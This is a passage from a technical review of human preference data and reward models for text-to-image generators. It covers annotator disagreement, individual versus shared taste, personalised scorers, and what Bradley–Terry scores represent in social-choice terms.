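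In a blind study, 30 volunteers judged the versions tuned on the ensemble, with 100 pairs of images per comparison. In the two closest comparisons Yuan and colleagues report, apparently those against the generators before training, the ensemble versions won 45 percent and tied 40 percent in one, and won 40 percent and tied 43 percent in the other. People therefore preferred the ensemble versions' images more than twice as often as the other images. The study did not include versions trained on a single scorer, so it supports training on the ensemble but does not show that combining scorers caused the improvement.

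Later experiments by the same group suggest that the ensemble's scorers still share some errors. The group compared the ensemble with CaPO, an existing method that combines scorers by their predicted win rates and also uses a different training loss. For FLUX.1 Fill, CaPO's results were lower than the ensemble's on eight of the nine scorers, but its GPT-4 rating was higher, at 88.5 compared with 87.6. The researchers see this as a sign that the ensemble still produces some reward hacking. The nine scorers can't provide an independent check because they were all used to choose the training images.

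Giving more weight to better scorers raised GPT-4's rating for FLUX.1 Fill further, to 89.2. However, the weights came from GPT-4's ratings of the earlier versions, so the higher rating partly reflects training toward GPT-4's preferences. Dropping VQAScore, the weakest scorer, raised the rating nearly as much, to 89.0.

Yuan and colleagues then combined their average ranks with CaPO's loss and found that this strengthened the scorers' shared biases. To compensate, they gave more weight to CLIP score and Perception Encoder, which they had earlier judged unreliable as evaluators. Both match images with text and have no training on human preferences. A scorer that predicts people's choices poorly can still improve a combination if its errors differ from the other scorers' errors.

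## Do people disagree by mistake or because their tastes differ?

If each person votes once on a pair of images, the votes can't show whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because they are guessing, however many people vote. Suppose annotators compare a watercolour and a photograph made from the same prompt. If half of them always choose the watercolour and half always choose the photograph, two annotators drawn at random agree 50 percent of the time. They also agree 50 percent of the time if nobody has a preference and everyone guesses.

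Asking people to choose between the same two images twice can help show whether they disagree by mistake or because their tastes differ. People with firm tastes would repeat their choice 100 percent of the time, while people who guess would repeat it 50 percent of the time.

Most people fall between these extremes. Let q be the probability that one particular person chooses the first image on any one occasion. The vote share p is the average of q over everyone. If nothing but q connects a person's two choices, they match with probability q² + (1 − q)², and the average over people is:

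repeat rate = p² + (1 − p)² + 2 × (variance of q)

Without the variance term, this is the rate at which two different people agree. People therefore repeat their own choices at least as often as they agree with others, and the difference measures how much q varies from person to person. For the watercolour and the photograph, q is 1 for half the people and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.25 and the difference is 50 points. If everyone guesses, the variance and the difference are both zero.

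A repeat test can still mislead. People who remember their first answer may give it again to be consistent, which makes their tastes look firmer than they are. If someone's answer changes because their mood did, the change looks like an error. Someone who habitually clicks on the left image will appear to have stable taste unless the researchers swap the images' positions for the repeat.

### Five reasons for a split vote

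| Reason | Does the person repeat the choice? | Data that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often not, even on easy pairs | Wrong answers on pairs with an obvious winner, very short response times |
| Near-indifference | Not on close pairs, but usually on others | Ratings of how strong each preference is |
| Unclear prompt | Usually | Each person's reading of the prompt, and new votes on a clearer version |
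| Different weights on beauty and on matching the prompt | Usually | Separate ratings of the two qualities |
| Stable individual taste | Usually | Different ratings of beauty itself, which last over time and carry over to other images |

A repeat test separates carelessness and indifference from the other three reasons for disagreement, but it doesn't separate those three from each other. Given the prompt "a crane by the river", one annotator may picture a bird and another a machine, and each will choose the same image every time. If the disagreement disappears when the prompt is changed to "a crane, the bird, by the river", the wording was the cause. Two other annotators might agree that the left image is more beautiful and the right image is closer to the prompt, but choose differently because one cares more about beauty and the other about matching the prompt. If two annotators disagree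 about which image is more beautiful, the cause is individual taste.

Few datasets have the information needed to tell mistakes from differences in taste. The HPD v2 data from Wu and colleagues, for example, has no repeat votes and doesn't identify the annotators, so nobody can check whether the same people vote together against the majority on similar images.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators comparing pairs of images chose image A 52.8 to 70.0 percent of the time and called ties 0 to 25.7 percent of the time, depending on the annotator. They could have varied this much because some habitually favoured one side, because their tastes differed, or because they used ties differently. Annotators who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. The researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality, but those annotators may simply have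 found more of the images equally good. Showing some pairs again with the sides swapped would help to separate these explanations.

### How often people repeat a choice

No one seems to have published a repeat test on pairs of generated images. The closest recent example, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), uses text. Participants compared two answers to the same query and rated one as much better than the other, slightly better, or about the same. Some of them later judged the same comparisons again.

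| First answer | Same side on repeat (percent) |
|---|---|
| Much better | 73.9 |
| Slightly better | 58.6 |
| All 75 comparisons | 68.0 |

People repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences and 17 of 29 slight ones. Near-indifference between the images would explain why people repeated slight preferences less often, but with so few comparisons the 15-point gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. Indifference is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences.

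A participant who preferred one answer and later called the two about the same counts as inconsistent, so the repeat rate would probably be higher if people had to pick one answer. People may also be more consistent about images, which they can take in at a glance, than about long answers. So the 68.0 percent repeat rate is at best a rough guide to how often people would repeat a choice between images.

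### Shared and individual taste in faces and art

Psychologists have studied this question for longer, usually with ratings of single images. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that experts on facial attractiveness had misread a common statistic, Cronbach's alpha, as proof that people largely share the same standards. Alpha measures how reliable the average rating of a group is. For k raters whose ratings have an average correlation of r with one another, it is approximately:

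alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 48 raters and an average correlation of only 0.2 between pairs of raters, Cronbach's alpha is 0.92, so a group's average can be very stable even when its members have quite different tastes.

Hönekopp instead had people rate the same faces twice and divided the variation in their ratings into parts. Shared taste is the part that depends only on the face. Individual taste is the part that depends on the combination of face and rater and appears in both ratings. With only one rating, he could not have separated individual taste from error. He found that shared and individual taste contributed about equally to judgments of faces.

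Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used this method to compare faces with abstract art. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students, rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and did so again a week later. About half of them were told to follow their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

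| Source of variation | Abstract art (percent) | Faces (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9 | 44.7 |
| Individual taste | 46.5 | 25.7 |
| Some people give higher ratings overall | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Error | 22.6 | 18.2 |

Small differences between the two sessions make up the rest. A person who rates every image highly could still prefer the same images as everyone else, so overall generosity doesn't affect choices between two images. Excluding generosity, individual taste makes up 74 percent of all taste for abstract art and 36 percent for faces.

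The women disagreed about the paintings mostly because their tastes differed. Two women's ratings correlated at about 0.2 on average, but a woman's ratings correlated at 0.71 on average with her own ratings a week later. For faces, the correlations were about 0.5 and 0.80.

The other half of the women rated the images as they thought people in general would. The individual share fell from 74 to 68 percent for art and from 36 to 27 percent for faces. So asking annotators to predict the public's ratings might remove only a little of their individual taste, particularly when the images are abstract.

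Estimates of error differ considerably. *Facial attractiveness*, a review, attributes about 25 percent of the variation in ratings of faces to shared taste, 25 percent to individual taste and 50 percent to error, meaning variation within the same rater. Its ratio of shared to individual taste matches Hönekopp's, but its estimate of error is far higher than Leder and colleagues'.

According to the review, individual taste also plays a larger role when the faces are similar, as in a beauty contest. Leder and colleagues chose images that ranged from well liked to disliked, which increases the role of shared taste. Two images that one generator makes from the same prompt are probably more alike than two random paintings from Leder's set, so individual taste could account for more of the disagreement about them.

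Agreement also depends heavily on subject matter. In *Beauty and the beholder*, Vessel and Rubin (2010) found that tastes were highly individual for abstract images but not for real-world scenes. They explain the difference by the meanings people attach to images, which are similar for a beach or a car park but vary for an abstract shape. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes Vessel and Rubin's observers as consistent in their own preferences even where they agreed little with one another.

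Vessel and other colleagues later extended the comparison in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*. People agreed more about natural landscapes than about the exteriors of buildings. Their judgments were equally reliable for both, so the lower agreement about buildings can't be explained by people being less sure of what they liked. In its summary of the study, the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) reports the most shared taste for faces, then landscapes, and very little for architecture or artworks. The institute adds that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. This is probably an exaggeration, because little shared taste means that people's preferences are mostly unrelated, not that they are opposite.

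The twin study *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* found that family environment influences how typical a person's taste in abstract images is. Random mistakes wouldn't run in families, so this is some evidence that people's tastes differ, but carelessness might run in families too.

### The accuracy ceiling for one person

The common accuracy ceiling applies to models that give everyone the same answer. A model of one person can pick the image that this person usually prefers, and it will be right with probability max(q, 1 − q). The personal ceiling is the average of max(q, 1 − q) over people and pairs.

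Suppose 70 percent of people choose the first image with probability 0.8, and the other 30 percent choose it with probability 0.2. The first image's vote share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 percent, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right at most 62 percent of the time. A model that predicts each person's choices separately can be right 80 percent of the time. Two people chosen at random agree 53 percent of the time, and one person asked twice gives the same answer 68 percent of the time.

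The personal ceiling is never lower than the common one, but the two can be equal even when people differ. If half the people choose the first image with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6, both ceilings are 75 percent, because the first image is the best guess for everyone. People would repeat their choices 67 percent of the time and agree with each other 62.5 percent of the time. A repeat rate above the agreement rate therefore shows that people differ, but not that a personal model would be more accurate. A personal model can be more accurate only if people differ in which image they usually choose.

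The earlier bounds on the common ceiling also apply to the personal ceiling, with the repeat rate in place of the agreement rate. If people repeat their choices 68 percent of the time, as in the text experiment, the personal ceiling is between 68 and 80 percent.

A single estimate needs a further assumption. Suppose the strength of a person's preference for one image over another is the sum of shared taste, individual taste and error, each with its own normal distribution. If two choices match with probability M, the correlation between the preferences behind them is ρ = sin(π × (M − 1/2)), and:

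ceiling = 1/2 + arcsin(√ρ) / π

The formula gives the common ceiling when M is the rate at which two people agree, and the personal ceiling when M is the rate at which one person repeats a choice. It has a square root because M measures agreement between two choices that both contain error, while the ceiling measures agreement between one such choice and an error-free prediction.

For the women who followed their own taste, the variation that Leder and colleagues measured implies these rates for choices between two random images from the same set:

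| | Two people agree (percent) | Common ceiling (percent) | One person repeats (percent) | Personal ceiling (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract art | 56 | 64 | 76 | 83 |
| Faces | 67 | 75 | 79 | 85 |

The personal ceiling is about 10 points above the common one for faces and 18 to 19 points above it for abstract art. Nobody in the study chose between two images, so these figures depend on assuming normal distributions.

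For images made by generators, the repeat rate is missing. Annotators in ImageReward's data agreed 65.3 percent of the time, which puts the common ceiling at 73.8 percent under the same assumption. The personal ceiling then depends on how often they would have repeated their choices:

| Repeat rate (percent) | Personal ceiling (percent) | Points above the common ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 65.3 | 73.8 | 0 |
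| 68 | 76.1 | 2.3 |
| 75 | 81.8 | 8.0 |
| 80 | 85.6 | 11.8 |
| 90 | 92.9 | 19.1 |

If annotators were no more consistent with themselves than with one another, personal models would have nothing to gain.

### Predicting choices from a user's history

A person's past choices give another way to separate taste from error. Nobody can predict a random mistake, so if earlier choices improve predictions of later ones, some of that person's disagreement with others must be stable. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and three groups have used these histories to train or test personal models.

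In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on data from 2,267 users and tested it on 70 others. For each test user, the model received eight earlier comparisons, each with a liked and a disliked image, and then predicted new choices.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) also used eight earlier comparisons. Its model, PIGReward, writes an explanation of each past choice. It uses these explanations to identify which qualities matter to the user, then scores both images on those qualities and picks a winner.

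Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, treated taste as a set of personal weights. They compressed 512 visual attributes, such as art style, colour palette and mood, into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score images on each. A user's score for an image is the weighted sum of these 50 values, with the weights fitted to that user's past choices using the Bradley–Terry loss. Each weight is a common value plus a personal deviation. A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the user's choices clearly support a larger one, which helps when the user has made few choices. They tested the method on 631 users, with 50 held-out pairs for each.

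| Study | Personal model (percent) | Common score (percent) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | 61.7 | 57.7 (PickScore) | 4.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 63.8 | 59.9 (UnifiedReward-Think) | 3.8 |
| Bai and colleagues | 77.1 | 69.5 (the same model with common weights) | 7.6 |

The accuracies can't be compared between studies, even though all the choices come from Pick-a-Pic, because the studies used different pairs and probably treated ties differently. PickScore is right 70.5 percent of the time on its own test, 57.7 percent on Mo and colleagues' test and 51.0 percent on Lee and colleagues' test.

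The gains are also uncertain. Mo and colleagues trained PickScore on the same data as their own model, but their 8-billion-parameter network is far larger than PickScore's, so some of the four points could come from its size. They also report that their model stays accurate with a shorter history. This could mean that a few examples are enough to learn a user's taste, or that the model relies mostly on what everyone likes. Testing the model with another user's history would show which explanation is right.

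In the study by Lee and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B, the network on which PIGReward is based, scored 61.5 percent without further training when given the same histories as PIGReward, which scored only 2.2 points higher. The study's results for the common scorers are hard to trust. With ties left out, HPSv2 scored 6.65 percent, although guessing between two images would score 50. The study's treatment of ties probably puts the common scorers at a disadvantage.

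Bai and colleagues have the best comparison, because their personal and common versions differ only in the weights. Personal weights improved results by 5.5 to 7.9 points in all four groups of users, from those with 11 to 20 training pairs to those with more than 60.

Even this gain may be partly an artefact of the app, which keeps the winning image on screen for the next comparison, so one image can appear in several of a user's pairs. Bai and colleagues held out pairs for testing but don't mention keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same split. If an image won in a training pair and appeared again in a test pair, the personal weights could have adapted to that image rather than to the user's general taste. Splitting each user's history by prompt would prevent this.

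Pick-a-Pic users also wrote their own prompts. A user who mostly asks for portraits may get weights that suit portraits, even though other people might make the same choices between those images. Only a dataset in which many people judge the same images can rule this out.

### People who guess another person's taste

Mo and colleagues compared their model with ten human experts, who were given the earlier choices of Pick-a-Pic users and asked to predict new ones. On 200 test cases, the experts were right 57.6 percent of the time and the model 60.45 percent. Mo and colleagues conclude that the model captures subtle preferences better than humans do, but a lead of less than three points is weak evidence for this, because with 200 cases each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older general model, scored 47.96 percent, no better than guessing.

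A person's facial reactions may be a better guide to their taste than their history. In *FERGI*, Feng, Ma and de Sa (2023) filmed 33 people as they looked at images made from their own prompts. A network trained on other participants' facial movements predicted 59.4 percent of their choices. PickScore predicted 63.3 percent, and a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward predicted 65.8 percent. Adding the facial reactions to this sum raised accuracy to 68.6 percent.

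The common scorers therefore miss something that shows on people's faces, but it may not be individual taste. A deformed hand might make anyone wince. A facial reaction could also reflect a passing mood. Filming several people as they look at the same images would show how much of the reaction they share.

### Prompts with room for interpretation

Lee and colleagues argue that Pick-a-Pic has too little variation between users to be a good test of personalisation. For their own dataset, PIGBench, they chose short, open-ended prompts and had GPT-4o expand each one into four versions that differ in style and content. A generator made one image from each version, and people ranked the four images. The dataset has rankings from 75 people.

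PIGReward was right 84.9 percent of the time on PIGBench, compared with 67.9 percent for the best common scorer. This 17-point lead is much larger than its lead on Pick-a-Pic, as expected when a prompt lets each person imagine something different. The researchers also removed sets of images that seemed unlikely to divide people, so the dataset is a good test of personal models but doesn't reliably show how often people disagree.

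The test seems to be tiny. With ties included, every accuracy that Lee and colleagues report on it is a multiple of 1/53 or halfway between two consecutive multiples, so it probably had 53 pairs, or at most a small multiple of that. If it had 53, PIGReward's lead over the best common scorer was nine pairs.

PIGBench also can't show whether people disagree because the prompt is unclear or because their tastes differ. Someone who prefers an oil painting of a castle to a photograph of one may have read the prompt as a request for a painting, or may like paintings whatever the prompt. Asking people what they had pictured before they saw the images would help distinguish the two.

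### Pairs on which users disagree

For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe et al., 2026), around 200 people gave about 70,000 ratings to 5,077 images from two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 15 people rated each image, so a difference between two users can't come from their having seen different images.

The PAMELA model predicts a rating from the image, the prompt and information about the user, such as age and gender. It also learns a separate set of numbers for each user in its training data. For a new user, it uses a few images that the user has rated to find the most similar users in the training data, then averages their numbers.

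Maerten and colleagues then selected pairs that different users had ranked in opposite orders. PAMELA correctly predicted 61.44 percent of 71,700 such preferences from users it had seen in training, and 55.23 percent of 13,000 from new users. If equal numbers of users prefer each image, a model that gives an image the same score for every user can be right at most 50 percent of the time, and PAMELA's higher accuracy would be direct evidence of stable individual taste.

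But these pairs are described only as having two or more conflicts, so they may not be evenly split. If ten people prefer one image and four prefer the other, a single score for everyone that picks the popular image is right 71 percent of the time. HPSv3's accuracy on the same pairs would show whether 50 percent is a fair baseline, but the analysis doesn't include it. The result for new users also comes from only 27 people, so its uncertainty is much larger than 13,000 preferences would suggest.

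Over all pairs from new users, PAMELA was right 66.3 percent of the time and HPSv3 64.3 percent. Even this two-point gain may not come from personalisation, because PAMELA was trained on images and ratings of the same kind as those in the test. A better comparison would test PAMELA on the same users with and without information about them.

People rated each image separately, and the pairs were formed afterwards, apparently without regard to the prompt. A user may have rated a forest higher than a sports car because they like forests. Learning this taste would help the model predict their preference in such pairs, but not between two images of the same forest.

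Maerten and colleagues also tested how much near-ties affect their results. On a continuous scale, people rarely give two images the same rating, so even a trivial difference counts as a preference. When the researchers removed pairs with similar ratings, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80 percent. They conclude that most of the errors came from noise in close ratings. That is plausible, but a large difference in rating also often means that most people find one image clearly better. HPSv3 improved almost as much as PAMELA, which suggests that shared taste explains many of the strong preferences.

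### Do people prefer images made for them?

In a blind study, Maerten and colleagues had people choose between images made from the same prompt. A language model had rewritten the prompts to raise the score from PAMELA, HPSv3 or Q-Align, another common scorer. The study used 18 prompts and six users from PAMELA's training data. The last column shows the expected choices calculated from the Elo ratings.

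| Prompt rewritten for | Elo | Preferred to the original image (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person judging | 1065 | 57 |
| PAMELA, for another user | 1038 | 53 |
| No one (original image) | 1016 | 50 |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42 |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37 |

People would choose an image made for them over one made for another user about 54 percent of the time. This comparison tests individual taste better than the one with HPSv3, because the same model produced both images and only the intended user differed. The effect is small, and six users are too few to show how common it is.

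Bai and colleagues report a larger effect, but they used no human judges. Given a profile of each user's past choices, GPT-5.5 picked the personalised image over the ordinary one 63.0 percent of the time. PickScore, HPS, CLIP score and the aesthetic predictor scored the personalised image higher only 45.4 to 52.0 percent of the time. The personalised images seem to differ in ways that don't raise common scores, but only the users could confirm that they liked those images better.

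### How far apart are the two ceilings?

For pairs of generated images that are close in quality, the personal ceiling is probably 5 to 15 points above the common one. This estimate is a judgment based on indirect evidence. If two people agree 65.3 percent of the time, it corresponds to people repeating their own choices about 71 to 84 percent of the time. The repeat rates derived from Leder and colleagues' ratings, 76 percent for abstract art and 79 percent for faces, fall within that range.

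The 7.6-point gain from Bai and colleagues' personal weights is also within the range, but it isn't a direct estimate. A personal model may have learned a user's taste only partly, which would make the gain too small, and repeated images may have made it too large. The two-point gain on PAMELA's new users is below the range, perhaps because a person's taste is hard to learn from a few ratings.

To estimate directly how often people repeat their choices, researchers would need many people to judge the same pairs twice, some weeks apart and with the sides swapped. Maerten and colleagues may already have some of this data. Each prompt in their blind study had nine images, which make 36 pairs, so six people judging 18 prompts could make at most 3,888 comparisons without anyone repeating a pair. The study has 7,650 comparisons, almost twice as many. If only six people took part, they must have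 judged many pairs more than once, and their answers would show how often they chose the same generated image again.

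## What does one score represent when people differ?

Suppose annotators rank three images made from the same prompt, and their rankings fall into three groups:

| Share of annotators (percent) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

Each annotator has a consistent order, but the group's majority preferences form a loop. A beats B with 65 percent of the votes (40 + 25), B beats C with 75 percent (40 + 35), and C beats A with 60 percent (35 + 25). No set of scores can match all three majorities. This loop is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the 18th century.

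A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many votes on these images, with each pair shown equally often, gives B a score of about 0.13, A 0.07 and C −0.20. Its predictions are far from the real votes:

| Pair | Prefer the first image (percent) | Model's prediction (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 65 | 48 |
| B and C | 75 | 58 |
| A and C | 40 | 57 |

The model ranks B first, although 65 percent of people prefer A to B. If it predicts each vote by picking the higher-scoring image, it is right (35 + 75 + 40) / 3 = 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The order A, B, C would be right 60 percent of the time, the most any single order can achieve here. A model that predicted each pair separately, without scores, would be right 66.7 percent of the time.

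### The Borda count

The fitted scores get individual pairs wrong because training matches each image's total wins, not its separate results. The loss reaches its minimum when, for every image:

average predicted share of votes against the others = average actual share

The model predicts that A will get 48.3 percent of the votes against B and 56.7 percent against C, an average of 52.5 percent. A actually gets 65 percent against B and 40 percent against C, which also average 52.5 percent.

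This average is the image's Borda count, named after a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. It is 55 percent for B, 52.5 for A and 42.5 for C. An image with a higher score always has more predicted wins against the same opponents. Since each image's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins, the scores must rank the images in the same order as their Borda counts.

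*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for choices with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each option that the model can set freely. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the underlying identity goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, but the early versions assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, which the later result doesn't require.

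Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an image's Borda count is the average of the scores it gets from each person's ranking. With three images, a first place counts as 1, a second as 0.5 and a third as 0. B is ranked first by 35 percent of people and second by 40 percent, so it gets 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.55. It wins because only 25 percent rank it last, compared with 35 percent for A and 40 percent for C.

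Even without a cycle, the image with the highest Borda count may not be the one a majority prefers. Suppose 60 percent of people rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40 percent rank B first, C second and A third. A beats each of the other images with 60 percent of the votes, so its Borda count is 60 percent. B's is 70 percent, because 40 percent of people prefer it to A and everyone prefers it to C. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for breadth of acceptability, and mention the classic objection that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

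People can also manipulate the result. If a quarter of the annotators who rank A first in the cycle claim to like B least, B's count falls from 55 to 50 percent and A comes first with 52.5 percent. Hired annotators have little reason to do this, but a company voting on its own generator's images would have one.

### When the conditions don't hold

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which deals with public voting sites, notes that the Borda result can fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. If annotators in the cycle example compared A and B twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted order would be A, B, C. Pick-a-Pic has the same kind of imbalance because its app kept each winning image for the next comparison. The rankings in HPD v2 are balanced within each group of images, since they compare every pair once.

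Near-duplicates can also change the result. If a fourth image is almost identical to B, and people are evenly split between the two copies, A averages (65 + 65 + 40) / 3, or 56.7 percent, while each copy of B averages (35 + 75 + 50) / 3, or 53.3 percent. A moves into first place, although nobody's preferences among the original images have changed. A generator that makes very similar images from a prompt could therefore affect the scores just by supplying more of them.

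A real reward model can't set each image's score independently, because one network computes them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem for scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. In some constructed cases, the model that best fits the votes ranks option A below option B even though every annotator prefers A. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens with images, but it means a trained scorer may not follow the Borda count even when the votes are balanced.

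Training on majority labels changes the voting rule. If every vote on a pair counts for the winning side, the fitted scores rank images by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the 60–40 example, A would come first, as most people want. In the cycle, each image wins one majority vote, so all three would get the same score. HPSv3's training filter, which removed pairs with close votes, would probably have discarded all three pairs in the cycle.

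Cycles matter only if they are common. Checking sets of three is enough to find them, because *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that any longer cycle contains a three-way one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses another measure, the "cycle sum", which must be zero for a score to fit the votes exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it is the sum of the log-odds around the loop, here 0.62 + 1.10 + 0.41, or 2.12 before the terms are rounded.

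Both papers are about language models. The HPD v2 test set would be a good place to count cycles in image preferences, because ten people ranked each group of images. With only ten votes per pair, though, some cycles would appear by chance.

### Five things a score could aim at

The Borda count describes what training produces, which may not be what developers want. They could have at least five targets in mind:

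| Target | Closest available data | Main weakness of the data |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice | Panel votes in HPD v2 and HPDv3 | Depends on who is on the panel |
| The average person's satisfaction | Ratings from many people, as in PAMELA | People use rating scales differently |
| The prompt author's wish | Pick-a-Pic choices | One person's choice, made under unknown circumstances |
| An expert's judgment | The professional artists' answers for HPDv3 | Experts can disagree, and the artists judged only 600 pairs |
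| What people would prefer on reflection | None of the preference datasets | Nobody knows how much reflection is enough |

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair of images in which the one that followed the prompt received the lower score. The prompt asked for a low-quality, noisy picture with poor lighting and no background detail, and one image followed these instructions. The other was generated from the original prompt, which asked for none of these flaws, and looked clean. HPSv3 scored both against the prompt that asked for noise, and gave the clean image 11.56 and the noisy one 0.17.

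Suppose 70 percent of people rate the clean image 7 out of 10 and the noisy one 6, while the other 30 percent rate the clean image 4 and the noisy one 9. Most people prefer the clean image, but the noisy one has the higher average rating, 6.9 to 6.1, and better fits the author's request. An expert might choose the clean image because the noise is badly done, or the noisy one because it is more expressive. Someone who preferred the clean image might change their mind after learning that the noise was deliberate.

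**Majority and average.** You can't tell from votes alone which image has the higher average rating. If the 30 percent had rated the noisy image 5 instead of 9, they would still have voted for it, but its average would have been 5.7, below the clean image's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

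They also use a simulation to show how far the Borda count can depart from the average. Each option has a value from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 give everyone satisfaction equal to their value, while those above 0.8 give half the people twice their value and the other half nothing. Average satisfaction still equals the option's value in both cases, but the fitted scores drop sharply for the divisive options. By the Borda count, a divisive option with an average of 0.9 ranks level with one that gives everyone about 0.4.

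Ratings show how strongly people prefer an image, which votes do not, but a person who uses the whole scale has more influence on the average than one who stays near the middle. On images rated by new users in the PAMELA study by Maerten and colleagues, HPSv3 put 67.7 percent of pairs in the same order as the average rating and 64.3 percent in the same order as an individual's rating. This is some evidence that a common score is closer to average opinion than to any one person's.

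The majority preference also depends on who votes. Guo and colleagues note that about 89 percent of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40. Entry tests and the removal of close calls narrowed the range of opinions further.

**The prompt author's wish.** For a larger test, Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary photo captions and had a language model rewrite them to ask for qualities that people usually dislike, such as clashing colours or bleak emotions. Generators made an image from each version. The researchers then tested whether scorers, given the rewritten prompt, chose the image that fitted it better:

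| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting image (percent) |
|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 |
| MPS | 70.6 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| HPS | 83.5 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| CLIP-L | 91.3 |
| BLIP-L | 96.5 |

The two networks without preference training, CLIP-L and BLIP-L, did best. PickScore and HPS, which were trained on the choices of people who use image generators, both beat the four scorers trained mainly on hired annotators' choices. This is consistent with users favoring images that match their own requests, but the scorers also differ in other ways.

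A language model supplied the correct answers, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings (weighted kappa 0.80). But the published figures imply that the correct answer was nearly always the image made from the rewritten prompt, so a scorer that just gave noisy, gloomy images higher scores would have done very well. The test is therefore good evidence that HPSv3 is biased towards conventional beauty, but weaker evidence that CLIP can judge whether images match unusual requests.

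A separate test with edited faces found the same bias. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the face that matched the prompt 19 percent of the time when the prompt specified anger and 44 percent when it specified sadness. In both cases it usually scored the happy face higher.

One objection is that qualities such as blur are technical faults, and that pleasing most people is a practical default. Guo and colleagues reply that most of the qualities they tested are choices of style, and that general preferences may set the default but should not override an explicit request. This reply is strong when a user asks for noise, but it doesn't settle what to do when the prompt doesn't specify a style, and most prompts leave a great deal open.

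Guo and colleagues note that HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished generated images can score 10 to 15. This is weak evidence that HPSv3 undervalues great art, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts. Their test with real photographs is better evidence because it compares two images under the same prompt. HPSv3 scored deliberately blurred, grainy or otherwise rough photographs 5.90 points lower on average than clean generated images, even though the prompt described the rough style.

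They also mention Fauvism, Expressionism and abstract art, which critics at first rejected and later valued. An early majority vote would have missed this later change in opinion. But most of the later admirers were not the people who had rejected these movements, so the change doesn't show what the first viewers would have preferred after more thought. Asking the same people again after they had lived with an image, or heard the case for it, would come closer to showing that.

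### Does disagreement mean there is no true preference?

Halpern and colleagues describe a common assumption behind reward models, that annotators who disagree are giving noisy reports of one shared truth. An argument against it runs as follows:

1. People who see the same two images and the same prompt often choose differently.
2. Some of these differences are stable tastes and not slips.
3. If one image were truly preferable, everyone with a stable taste for the other would be mistaken.
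4. A person who sees both images clearly, and understands the prompt, isn't mistaken in liking one of them more.
5. So for pairs on which stable tastes differ, there is no true preference for a score to recover.

The studies of faces and art support the second step, and the personalised models support it less firmly. The fourth step is plausible for a choice between a watercolour and a photograph, but less so for many other pairs. Someone who overlooks a sixth finger or misreads the prompt may change their choice once they notice the mistake.

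People mostly agree when one image is much better, as in comparisons of GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, so a scorer has a clear target there. This limits the argument to closely matched pairs, but developers of strong generators need to judge those pairs. Agreement also shows only that people share a taste. They could all like vivid colours without that taste being correct in any deeper sense.

A second reply is that noisy judgments would produce disagreement even if everyone shared the same order of preference. Suppose everyone likes image A slightly more than image B, but their mood and attention vary, so that A gets only 55 percent of the votes. With 1,000 independent votes, A's share is more than three standard errors above 50 percent, and the common order is clear. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this reply a formal basis by showing that the fitted scores recover the order of average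 liking if people's deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every image.

The same theorem covers some differences in taste, because the deviations can come from differences between people as well as from moods. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) attributes the model's randomness to each annotator's personal bias, and assumes that the difference between the biases for two options follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. That assumption is doubtful for images, because the spread of opinion depends on the image. Almost everyone dislikes a badly distorted face, but opinions on an abstract painting vary widely.

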